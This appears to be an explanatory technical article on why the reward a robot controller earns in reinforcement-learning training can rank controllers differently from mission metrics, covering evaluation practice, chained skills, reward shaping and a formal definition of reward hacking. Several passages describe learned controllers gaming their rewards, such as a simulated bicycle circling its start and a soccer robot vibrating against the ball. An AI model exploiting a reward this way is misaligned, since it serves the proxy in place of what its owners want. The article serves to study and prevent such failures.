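# Training reward and mission performance in learned robot controllers

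## How a controller is trained on reward and tested on its mission

A robot's controller is the function that turns sensor readings, such as joint angles and gyroscope data, into motor commands, often 50 times a second. Engineers traditionally worked out a strategy for the task and then coded the controller by hand. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that Boston Dynamics, which builds legged robots, tried another approach because people struggle to come up with a strategy for problems like walking reliably over any ground. Reinforcement learning leaves the search for a strategy to an algorithm. The engineer supplies a simulator and a formula that calculates a number, the reward, at each step. The algorithm then adjusts the controller by trial and error to maximize the total reward.

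The robot's owner wants results other than reward, such as completed deliveries or few crashes. Reward is usually related to these results because someone wrote it with the mission in mind. But one controller can earn more reward than another and still do worse on the mission, so mission performance has to be measured in a separate test, with learning switched off.

### The training loop

At each training step, the controller (also called a "policy") receives simulated sensor readings and outputs an action. The simulator advances the physics by a fraction of a second. The reward function converts the result into a number, and the training algorithm records the readings, the action and the number. After a batch of steps, the algorithm changes the controller's parameters, normally the weights of a neural network, to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The next batch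 starts with the updated controller.

The algorithm can only compare actions that the controller has tried, so training needs some randomness, known as exploration. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the network outputs the mean and spread of a distribution of actions, and during training the software draws each command at random from that distribution.

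Training a controller takes a lot of practice. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) trained a controller for a legged robot with 12 motorised joints in 4,096 simulations at once, for a total of 1.966 billion steps. At 50 steps a second, that is about 15 months of robot time.

A walking reward might pay for matching the commanded speed and subtract something for wasted energy and slipping feet. The algorithm does not chase the next payment alone. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over a run, in which later rewards usually count for less:

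$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end and makes learning less noisy, but it also reduces the influence of later rewards. The weights 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on add up to 1/(1 − $\gamma$), which is 100 when $\gamma$ = 0.99, so the entire future weighs as much as 100 steps at full value. At 50 steps a second, that is 2 seconds. The legged controller above used these two settings. The weight declines gradually, so a reward 2 seconds away still counts for 37% of its full value, and one 10 seconds away for less than 1%.

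With the same 0.99, a controller that decides only 10 times a second has a horizon of 10 seconds. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) deals with this by first choosing the horizon in physical time, $T_h$, and then computing $\gamma$ from 1/(1 − $\gamma$) = $T_h/\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions. A two-second horizon is plenty for staying upright, because a bad step affects balance almost at once, but it is very short for a job in which the robot has to save battery charge now to get home forty minutes later.

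### Two scores for one controller

Write $\pi$ for a controller. Its expected return is

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

an average over the starting states and random events of the simulator. A system metric measures what the whole robot or fleet achieves, such as the share of deliveries completed. In the simplest case it is also an average,

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(\text{run})\big],$$

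where $M$ grades a complete run and the average covers the conditions that the job will bring. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) sets up the problem this way for physical robots, with a score between 0 and 1 in each environment and a mean over a distribution of real environments. Mission-level performance means the system metrics taken over a complete job under those conditions.

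Controllers can be ranked by return or by a system metric. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that different metrics typically produce different rankings. A ranking reversal occurs when the controller with the higher return scores worse on the system metric.

Reward is a component-level proxy for the performance of the whole system. It measures one controller's behaviour at each step in a simulator. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) draws a similar line between mission-level metrics, such as completion, safety and time, and skill-level metrics, such as grasp stability and placement error. A table-setting robot could place every fork to the millimetre and still fail because the camera missed a plate or the navigation controller parked the arm out of reach. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*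 (2024) applies to learned controllers a point well known to safety engineers, that systems made of reliable components can still have accidents.

The simulator also adds errors. Lee notes that many simulators pause the physics while the network computes its next action. A physical robot keeps moving during that time, so each command responds to a slightly old measurement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some controllers trained on peg insertion learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but required timing and gripper accuracy that the hardware could not reliably deliver. The difference between performance in simulation and on the physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap, and the return earned in training does not measure it.

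Other component measures have the same weakness. Some robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, without a reward, and developers track the error between the controller's actions and the human's on demonstrations kept out of training. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which tested only four types of controller on one low-cost arm, the configuration with the lowest error performed worst on the physical arm. The error was no guide to which controller to use, though for some types it was still a sound guide to when to stop training.

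Another obstacle is that return is a sum over steps, and many system metrics are not. Crashes per kilometre, for example, is a ratio of two totals. A robot that crashes once in a 1 km run and never in a 9 km run has a rate of 0.1, although the average of the two runs' rates is 0.5. No fixed reward per step adds up to that ratio. Success is also often all or nothing. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) proposes metrics built on "always" conditions, such as a robot arm's hand staying above a set height whenever the arm is in contact with the bowl it pushes. A single violation fails the whole run, even though one bad step in a thousand barely changes a sum.

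A designer could give a reward of 1 at the end of every successful run and nothing otherwise, so that the undiscounted expected return equals the success rate. But it is hard for a controller to learn from so little feedback. Knox and colleagues observe that much of the value of a drive comes at its end, which makes it hard to credit the right earlier actions. They note that this makes it tempting to add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning without measuring the desired outcome.

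### Testing with learning switched off

In non-learning mode, the controller runs with fixed parameters and no exploration, so the test measures only its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) describes a qualification process for learned controllers that places this evaluation after training and before integration into the larger system, with formal approval as a further stage.

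Training produces many saved versions of a controller's parameters, called checkpoints, and researchers must choose one to freeze for the final test. Choosing the checkpoint that does best in that test inflates the reported score. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards computed from images, avoids this by naming the checkpoint in advance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, trained a humanoid robot to balance on one leg. They used 720 of their 900 motions for training, 90 for choosing the checkpoint and 90 for the reported result.

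Next the tester removes the exploration noise, usually by sending the mean action instead of a random draw. Lee cautions that the two are not equivalent in general. For example, a wheeled robot that relied on random jitter to get out of corners might, without it, push against the same wall until the battery dies. The test should therefore choose actions the same way the deployed software will, including by sampling them if the software does.

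Aids used only in training are also removed before the test. A simulator can supply facts that no sensor on the robot measures, such as exact velocity, and many set-ups feed this privileged information to a second network, the critic, which estimates future return. Zhou and colleagues trained with such a critic and discarded it at deployment. In other set-ups, a "teacher" controller with privileged inputs trains a "student" without them, and the student is tested. Logging the reward is still useful, because a low return alongside a poor mission result may be a sign of under-optimisation, where the controller scores lower than it could on its own reward, rather than of a bad reward.

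The test conditions should be the same for every controller in the comparison and should include held-out conditions, meaning starting states, weather, routes or scenarios that training did not use. Evaluators also have to write down the definition of success beforehand. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three members of their team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup and then tip it over on the table. Two called it a failure and one called it a success.

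Their shirt-folding trials show how much the starting position can matter. Two controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so an uneven mix of starts could have produced a large but meaningless difference between them. After the lab was reorganised, a controller that had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of those positions succeeded in none of 8. The team recommends alternating the controllers within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running. Conditions are easier to match in simulation, where the *CriticHack* experiments used the same 512 random seeds for every reward they compared.

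How many runs are enough? Usually more than people do. A standard way to express the uncertainty of a success rate is the Wilson interval. For $k$ successes in $n$ runs, and with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it stretches from $m - h$ to $m + h$, where

$$m = \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad h = \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists confidence intervals for the success rate after ten trials. Ten successes give an interval from 72% to 100%, and five give 24% to 76%. With 100 trials, according to *RoboLab* (2026), the margin shrinks to about 10 points either way for a controller that succeeds half the time. Detecting a twenty-point difference between two controllers takes 57 matched pairs of runs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Rare events take even more runs to measure. Three hundred runs without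 a crash show only, at 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below about 1%.

All these runs use one frozen controller. Judging the training method takes several training runs with different random seeds, because the peg-insertion researchers found that changing the seed alone can produce controllers that differ in behavior and in how well they transfer to hardware.

Finally, the tester reports the system metrics with their intervals, the raw counts and an account of the failures. The account of the failures is easy to skip, but it can help an engineer see what to improve. One of the pancake-flipping controllers that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested completed the task in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and nearly always failed at picking it up afterwards.

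### Why the training curve is not enough

*Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes cumulative reward, measured during training or in a separate test, as the usual measure of learned controllers. Measuring it during training requires no separate test and gives a curve of return against steps. But the algorithm records that curve while the parameters are changing and exploration is on, under training conditions and in units of reward.

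Exploration sometimes makes little difference to the score. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework, reports little difference on Atari games between scores during training and scores with learning stopped. In *Position*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) plotted both for two standard algorithms and found the frozen controller's return smoother and somewhat higher. They expect much larger gaps where a single exploratory action can derail the robot. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains controllers under a safety limit, reports results both with and without exploration because the measured safety cost can differ appreciably between them. Vandergrift and colleagues also defend using the noisy training curve for a robot that will go on learning at work, because its owner bears the consequences of every exploratory mistake and the curve includes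 those mistakes. This defense doesn't apply to a controller that ships with frozen parameters.

All of these comparisons set one reward-based score against another, and reward measured without noise is still not mission performance. The balance study by Zhou and colleagues gives stronger evidence of the difference. They counted a run as a clean hold only if, for about 3.3 seconds, the standing foot never hopped, the raised foot never touched down, and the robot did not fall or stray far from the reference motion. Training reward levelled off once the robot could follow the motions. After that, it was essentially uncorrelated with the rate of clean holds, which varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints. The best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. It held 89 of the 90 test motions cleanly, but the rate fell to about 62% when the researchers added realistic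 sensor noise.

Survival time in training was no better a guide to mission performance. The full version and six variants, each missing one reward term or one input, all lasted between 465 and 490 of a possible 500 steps, but their clean-hold rates ranged from 73% to 99%.

These are single training runs, scored in a second simulator, and the lack of correlation between reward and success applies to the plateau, where reward has levelled off. Early in training, when the robot can barely stand, the two presumably rise together, so the reward curve is useful for checking whether training works at all. Lee advises tracking success and violations alongside reward, including on held-out conditions, because "rising reward can hide loopholes".

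### An invented delivery robot

A made-up case shows how a sensible-looking reward can favour the wrong controller. A delivery robot drives a 1,000 m route. The reward adds 1 per metre, subtracts 0.5 per second and subtracts 50 for a crash, which ends the run. For simplicity, crashes always happen halfway and rewards are not discounted. Controller A takes 400 seconds to finish the route and crashes in 10% of runs. Controller B takes 600 seconds and crashes in 1%.

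| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Return, completed run | 1,000 − 200 = 800 | 1,000 − 300 = 700 |
| Return, crashed run | 500 − 100 − 50 = 350 | 500 − 150 − 50 = 300 |
| Expected return $J_R$ | 0.90 × 800 + 0.10 × 350 = 755 | 0.99 × 700 + 0.01 × 300 = 696 |
| Deliveries completed $J_M$ | 90% | 99% |
| Crashes per kilometre | 0.105 | 0.010 |

A's average return is 59 points higher than B's, but A leaves ten times as many parcels undelivered. Its speed earns an extra 100 points on every completed run, while the crash penalty lowers its return by only 0.10 × 50 = 5 points on average. The size of the penalty determines how much crash risk the reward trades for speed. With a penalty of $P$ instead of 50, A's expected return is 760 − 0.1$P$ and B's is 696.5 − 0.01$P$. The two are equal at $P$ = 63.5/0.09, or about 706. The order by return matches the order by deliveries only when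 the penalty is above that value, which is about fourteen times the original.

Discounting would make matters worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 steps a second, a crash 200 seconds ahead of A is 10,000 steps away and has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴. No plausible crash penalty would affect a decision at the start of the route, such as which of two streets to take.

A short test could also miss the difference. Nine deliveries in ten runs give a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%, and ten in ten give 72% to 100%, so the two overlap heavily. With 100 runs each, 90 and 99 deliveries give intervals of 83% to 94% and 95% to 100%, with a narrow gap between them.

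A is better than B on some system metrics. If a crashed robot could restart immediately and at no cost, A would make about 8.5 deliveries an hour and B about 6. An operator who measures deliveries per hour and doesn't mind losing parcels would then be right to prefer A, and the reward would have ranked the two correctly for that operator.

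## Two controllers in sequence: when a local reward harms the next step

Many robots divide a job among several controllers. A warehouse robot might use one to drive to a shelf and another to pick up the item. Engineers can then write a simple reward for each part, but a controller can get better at its own part while leaving the robot badly placed for the next. In *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees*, Kartašev and Ögren (2023) observed this problem in a simulated task with two controllers, Move To and Push, and developed a remedy.

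### Why a faster approach made pushing worse

A behaviour tree is a diagram of conditions and controllers that determines which controller runs at each moment. Software goes through the tree from left to right at every time step, and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node succeeds only if all the nodes below it succeed, while a fallback node succeeds if any one of them does. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse tree that switches back to the grasping controller if the robot drops the item on the way. In effect, a tree splits all possible situations into regions and assigns a controller to each.

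The tree in the 2023 study has one condition and two controllers. A ball has to push a box into a goal area at the edge of a flat field, and the run fails if the ball or the box leaves the field. Move To runs while the ball is far from the box, and Push takes over once the distance falls below 2.5 times the box's side length. Both controllers apply a horizontal force to the ball, so the ball keeps its speed when control switches between them.

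Move To's local reward was 1 for reaching that boundary, −1 for failure and −0.001 for each time step. Push was hand-written and deliberately mediocre. It headed straight for a spot on the far side of the box from the goal, then straight at the box.

Push's reward fell as Move To improved during training, although Push's code never changed. Move To had learned to save time by arriving at high speed, and Push handled such starts poorly. Move To earned the same reward of 1 for every arrival, at any speed and on any side of the box. Arriving 50 steps sooner adds only 0.05 to its return before discounting, but if the ball then overshoots and leaves the field, the penalty of 1 counts against Push. The training software ended Move To's episode when Push took over, so later penalties could not affect Move To's return, whatever the discount factor.

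### Paying for a good hand-over

Kartašev and Ögren replaced that constant 1 with an estimate of how well Push would do from the state in which it took over. In reinforcement learning, the value function $v(s)$ measures this as the expected return from state $s$ under a given controller. The critic networks mentioned earlier estimate it. Push was hand-written, so they trained only a critic for it. Move To then received $\gamma v(s')$ on arrival, where $s'$ is the state at the hand-over.

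They illustrate the idea with a robot that leaves a room by one of two doors and then goes to an object, A, which is 11 steps from the lower door and 2 from the upper. A controller rewarded for leaving quickly takes the lower door whenever it is nearer. But going to the upper door shortens the whole trip if it adds fewer than nine steps to the exit, and adding the value at each door to the reward makes that detour the more rewarding choice.

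A lemma shows when this gives the best possible result. Call Move To's region $\Omega_1$ and Push's region $\Omega_2$, and let $v^*$ be the optimal value function of the whole task. First solve the pushing problem alone, with a reward of $-\infty$ for leaving $\Omega_2$, to get its optimal value function $v_2^*$. Then solve the approach problem, adding this amount to the reward on the step that leaves $\Omega_1$:

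$$v_+(s') = \begin{cases} \gamma v_2^*(s') & \text{if } s' \in \Omega_2 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The lemma states that the two solutions match $v^*$ in their own regions, so the pair performs as well as the best single controller for the whole task. The proof uses the Bellman equation,

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,s',a) + \gamma v^*(s')\big],$$

in which $p$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For a step across the boundary, the approach problem has $r + \gamma v_2^*(s')$ inside the brackets. That equals the term in the whole problem, because $v_2^*$ and $v^*$ agree inside $\Omega_2$. The equation has only one solution, so the values must agree in $\Omega_1$ too.

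The lemma assumes that every run of an optimal controller ends in $\Omega_2$ with a finite total reward, never leaves $\Omega_2$ after entering it, and gets there from $\Omega_1$ without passing through any other region. The second condition fails if the best strategy is to push, back away and approach again from another side. The lemma also needs exact values, but a critic only estimates them. If Push is fixed, the method gives the best Move To for that Push. For a longer chain, the designer starts with the last controller and works backwards, provided that optimal runs only move forward along the chain.

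### Five combinations from 10,000 starts

The researchers also trained a Push controller, rewarded for moving the box closer to the goal, and a single controller for the whole task. They trained a separate value-based Move To for each version of Push, then ran five combinations from 10,000 random starting states.

| Move To | Push | Mean reward, whole task | Success rate | Mean steps when successful |
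|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reward | Hand-written | −0.07 | 39.59% | 238 |
| Value-based | Hand-written | 1.40 | 96.69% | 276 |
| Local reward | Learned | 1.39 | 95.20% | 248 |
| Value-based | Learned | 1.57 | 99.86% | 204 |
| Single controller | – | 1.52 | 98.76% | 192 |

Changing only Move To's final reward cut failures with the hand-written Push from 6,041 to 331. The learned Push handled fast arrivals much better, probably because it had trained on the states that Move To produced, but the same change still cut its failures from 480 to 14. The tests used enough starts to estimate each success rate to within about one percentage point, though retraining with other random seeds could shift it by more.

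The study reports the separate rewards of Move To and Push only as training curves. With the hand-written Push, the value-based Move To gained reward more slowly than the local version had, while Push's reward kept rising. The five combinations ranked in the same order by whole-task reward ($J_R$) as by success rate ($J_M$). The problem was how the designers had divided the reward between the controllers.

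The single controller did nearly as well as the best pair, and Kartašev and Ögren say that a task this simple doesn't need two controllers. They intend the method for larger trees, such as one with 13 conditions and 8 actions, where separate parts are easier to build and change.

### Bi-CL: measuring help that disappears

Controllers that act at the same time can be mismatched too. *Bi-CL* (Hu, Shishika and colleagues, 2024) simulates teams of robots travelling past hazards such as fires. At each step, a robot chooses a movement and a hazard to guard against, which reduces the harm that hazard does to the team. Reinforcement learning trains a movement controller. Meanwhile, an optimiser with access to every robot's position makes the guarding choices, and a guarding controller learns to imitate them. After training, each robot has to choose its guarding action without the optimiser, while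 observing only some of its teammates.

The researchers therefore report two scores. The "RL-Reward" is the reward earned in training with the optimiser's help. The "T-Reward" is the average reward over 30 runs of the two learned controllers on their own. Subtracting the T-Reward from the RL-Reward gives the "R-Gap", the part of the training score that the robots can't reproduce.

To shrink the gap, Hu and colleagues added a penalty to the optimiser's objective for guarding choices that differ from the guarding controller's output. The penalty is the squared difference multiplied by a coefficient. The movement controller therefore trains alongside guarding that the robots can carry out. The coefficient starts near zero, so that the guarding controller can first learn from good examples, and rises along an S-shaped curve to a final value $c$.

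| Team | T-Reward, $c=0$ | R-Gap, $c=0$ | T-Reward, $c=10$ | R-Gap, $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 robots, 3 hazards | 51.83 | 1.34 | 53.17 | −0.45 |
| 4 robots, 4 hazards | 42.10 | 3.98 | 47.38 | −0.39 |
| 5 robots, 4 hazards | 56.31 | 4.79 | 60.08 | −0.04 |
| 5 robots, 4 hazards, seeing fewer teammates | 50.67 | 6.54 | 54.60 | −0.59 |

Adding the gap back to the T-Reward gives the training score. In the last row, the training score is 57.21 without the penalty and 54.01 with it, so someone choosing by training reward would have picked the version without the penalty, which did worse on its own. The same reversal occurs in the first and third rows.

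A small gap does not guarantee a higher T-Reward. With four robots and $c=1$, the gap fell from 3.98 to 1.55 while the T-Reward stayed at about 42, because only the training score dropped. At $c=50$ the gaps were close to zero, but every team earned less than at $c=10$. With a penalty this strong, the optimiser mostly copies the guarding controller, which leaves that controller little to learn from. Training also becomes unstable. The T-Reward is itself a reward, and Hu and colleagues report no separate system metric such as damage or arrival rate.

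### The cost of fitting controllers together

A Move To controller trained on one Push controller's values is tailored to that Push. In the two-door example, a robot trained to go on to object A tends to choose the upper door, which is the wrong choice if the next job is at object B, near the lower door. Kartašev and Ögren suggest adding the next job to the controller's inputs or, if nobody knows it in advance, averaging the values, weighted by how likely each job is. With a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B, the final reward would use $0.3v_A + 0.7v_B$. Averaging gives a reusable controller, but it is a compromise and may do badly before a job left out of the average. Replacing Push later would also make Move To's final reward out of date.

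In *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026) object that fitting skills to each other gives up the modularity that was the reason for separating them. They would rather leave trained skills unchanged and insert a short "bridge" controller between them. Stopping the robot between skills is simpler, but a humanoid that has to jump while running would lose its speed. They also want researchers to measure hand-overs separately, including their success rate and duration, because a success rate for the whole task doesn't distinguish hand-over failures from weak skills.

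### Chained skills in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) noted that simple chains fail when a controller meets a starting state it never saw in training. The problem was already familiar then, and it persists in much more capable systems.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent parallel to the ball and box in *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train small corrections to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The model controls a simulated arm that grasps a wrench, fits it onto a nut and turns it. A constant reward for each successful step raised grasping success from 87.1% to 98.4%, but the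 new grasps were worse for fitting the wrench. A network that predicts the next step's chance of success from camera images gave them an average score of 0.32, down from 0.64.

The three corrected skills succeeded in 98.4%, 92.2% and 99.2% of runs when tested separately from good starting states. The whole task succeeded in only 54.5% of runs, compared with about 90% expected if the hand-overs had caused no failures. Liu and colleagues then multiplied each success reward by the predicted chance that the next skill would succeed. Grasping success fell to 95.7%, but success on the whole task rose to 85.6%, close to the 87% expected from the skills' new separate success rates.

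This is nearly the 2023 remedy, except that Liu and colleagues trained a separate predictor instead of using the next skill's critic. The critic was trained from that skill's usual starting states, so its estimates may be wrong for the states in which the previous skill ends. To train the predictor, they collected 2,560 successful end states at each hand-over, ran the next skill five times from each, and used the results as training data.

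Poor hand-overs also occur without any reward. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) tested an imitation-trained model on 640 hand-overs between simulated kitchen skills. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time when run alone, but only 14.2% when run directly after another skill. Returning the arm to its starting pose raised success to 82.8%, and also putting leftover objects back in place raised it to 92.8%. In one pair, the robot opened a drawer and then hit it in all ten attempts to push a plate. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) selected the ten three-skill chains that failed most often. The skills succeeded 79% of the time when run alone, but only 7.6% of runs completed all three. Restoring the scene between skills raised that to 51.8%. A better reward could have prevented some of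 these failures, but so could training on scenes with open drawers.

In a warehouse simulation by Rietz and colleagues, separately trained controllers undid each other's work. The driving controller's reward covered progress and collisions but not holding on to the box, and the robot lost the box in about 55% of runs. The robot completed the whole job in 78% of 1,000 runs. Blocking actions that would undo a finished step, both during and after training, raised the success rate to 93%. Blocking them only after training instead lowered it to 44%, because the controllers had never learned to work without those actions.

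Designers can also adapt the later controller. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained reaching, grasping and lifting in that order, starting each skill from states in which the previous one had succeeded. Each skill's success rate in the chain was within three points of its rate alone, so the hand-overs caused few failures. The chain completed 85.8% of runs. A single controller averaged 91.4%, but one of its 15 training runs produced a controller that never succeeded, whereas the worst chain completed 66.7% of runs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Ball*, adapted both controllers for a simulated basketball player. They used the shooting controller's value function to reward the move that gathers the ball, and at the same time retrained the shooting controller on the states that this move produced. The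 player made 91.8% of its shots off the dribble.

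## Rewards tuned by hand: from a circling bicycle to a test of 30 experts

A reward can also produce unwanted behaviour in a controller that does the whole job alone. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 m away. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 m, according to their account as repeated in Klassen's (2016) university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

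A made-up example shows how circling can give more reward than riding to the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 m away and the reward is 1 for each metre closer and 0 for each metre farther away, without discounting. On a circle of radius 30 m, the bicycle gets 60 m closer during one half of the lap and 60 m farther away during the other, so each lap adds 60 to the total reward. Seventeen laps give 1,020 and leave the bicycle where it started, while riding straight to the goal gives 1,000 and can be done only once. The straight line still gives about three times as much reward per metre ridden, so circling gives more in total only in long runs with little discounting, or while the controller can't yet hold a straight course.

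Another lecture, Parr's *Shaping* (2024), describes a soccer robot with the same problem. The natural reward is for scoring goals, but goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again without trying to score. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the reward is for balancing. That reward could fail in the same way, but Randløv and Alstrøm blamed a different one.

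### Extra reward that cancels over a run

Klassen's lecture presents a paper of the same title, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The lecture's example is a line of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move between positions earns a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 for each move to the right. The safe alternative is to give each position a number, its "potential", and add the change in potential on every move. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move to the right still adds 3, but a move to the left now subtracts 3. The goal also has a potential of 9, so the last move adds nothing.

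| Total reward, starting at the left end | Original reward | Plus 3 for each move right | Plus change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten moves right and back, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, every detour adds to the total reward, so the bicycle gets the most reward by never arriving. With potentials, a detour lowers the total by 2, as it did under the original reward. Every finished run gets 9 more than under the original reward, whichever route it took.

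With discounting, the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential. Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Later states cancel in the same way, leaving only the first term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the last, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. A controller can't influence its starting state, so every controller's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking by return stays the same. Without discounting, this result requires every run to end and every ending to have the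 same potential.

Discounting can make the cancellation hard to see. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a robot standing still in a state with potential −100 receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 on every step. Over an endless run, these rewards have a discounted sum of 100, the same as a robot receives for travelling to a goal with potential 0. If the simulator cuts runs off after 200 steps, a term equal to 13% of the final potential remains, and the cancellation is no longer exact.

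Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change without the potential form can make a worse controller score highest, except for rescaling the whole reward. Kartašev and Ögren's hand-over bonus rightly lacks the potential form, because they wanted to change which way of approaching the box was best.

### What a limited amount of training finds

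The theorem concerns the ranking of controllers, but training may stop long before it reaches the best one. Parr warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and misdirect exploration, although it can't change the optimum. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, but finding that function would already solve the task.

A rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes a test from the 1999 paper on a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. A step towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so the researchers used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. They report that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time. Parr adds that using a potential has the same effect as using $\Phi$ as the algorithm's first guess of each state's value. Experience corrects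 a bad guess if training lasts long enough.

Adding a potential also does not fix flaws in the original reward. The invented delivery robot's reward would still rank the crash-prone controller A above B.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, an experimental study of a running humanoid, observes that most successful robot learning has relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards without the guarantee. Earlier studies of potentials had mostly used gridworlds or other small systems. Parr's claim that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper therefore seems too generous for robotics.

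### When can a proxy never mislead?

A reward with a potential added ranks controllers exactly as the original did. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when other proxies are safe. They call two rewards "hackable" if there are two controllers $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

When the true objective is also written as a reward, a ranking reversal is a pair of controllers in which one scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving a controller on the proxy can never make it worse on the true reward.

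One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is unsafe, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

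Safe proxies exist here because the robot has only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of controllers has at least one safe pair of rewards in which the two rewards rank the controllers differently and neither gives every controller the same score. If the set includes every controller that can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all controllers exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every controller the same score. The same condition applies when the set is limited to controllers that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

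The reason is that return is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state, and the reward sets the weights. Unless two rewards always agree on which behavior earns the higher return, some small change in those frequencies raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Controllers that mix actions freely can make that change.

In the delivery example, a crash penalty above about 706 put controllers A and B in the right order. With a penalty of 1,000, a controller C that finishes in 500 seconds and crashes in 2% of runs has an expected return of 722.5, compared with 686.5 for B, although C crashes twice as often. A higher penalty would put B and C in the right order but leave other pairs reversed.

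The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a true objective that adds up over steps, so it does not directly cover a metric such as crashes per kilometre. Its definition is also very strict, because one reversed pair of controllers makes a proxy hackable even if training would never produce either of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their conclusions conservative. They also describe earlier experiments with hand-made proxies, in which optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

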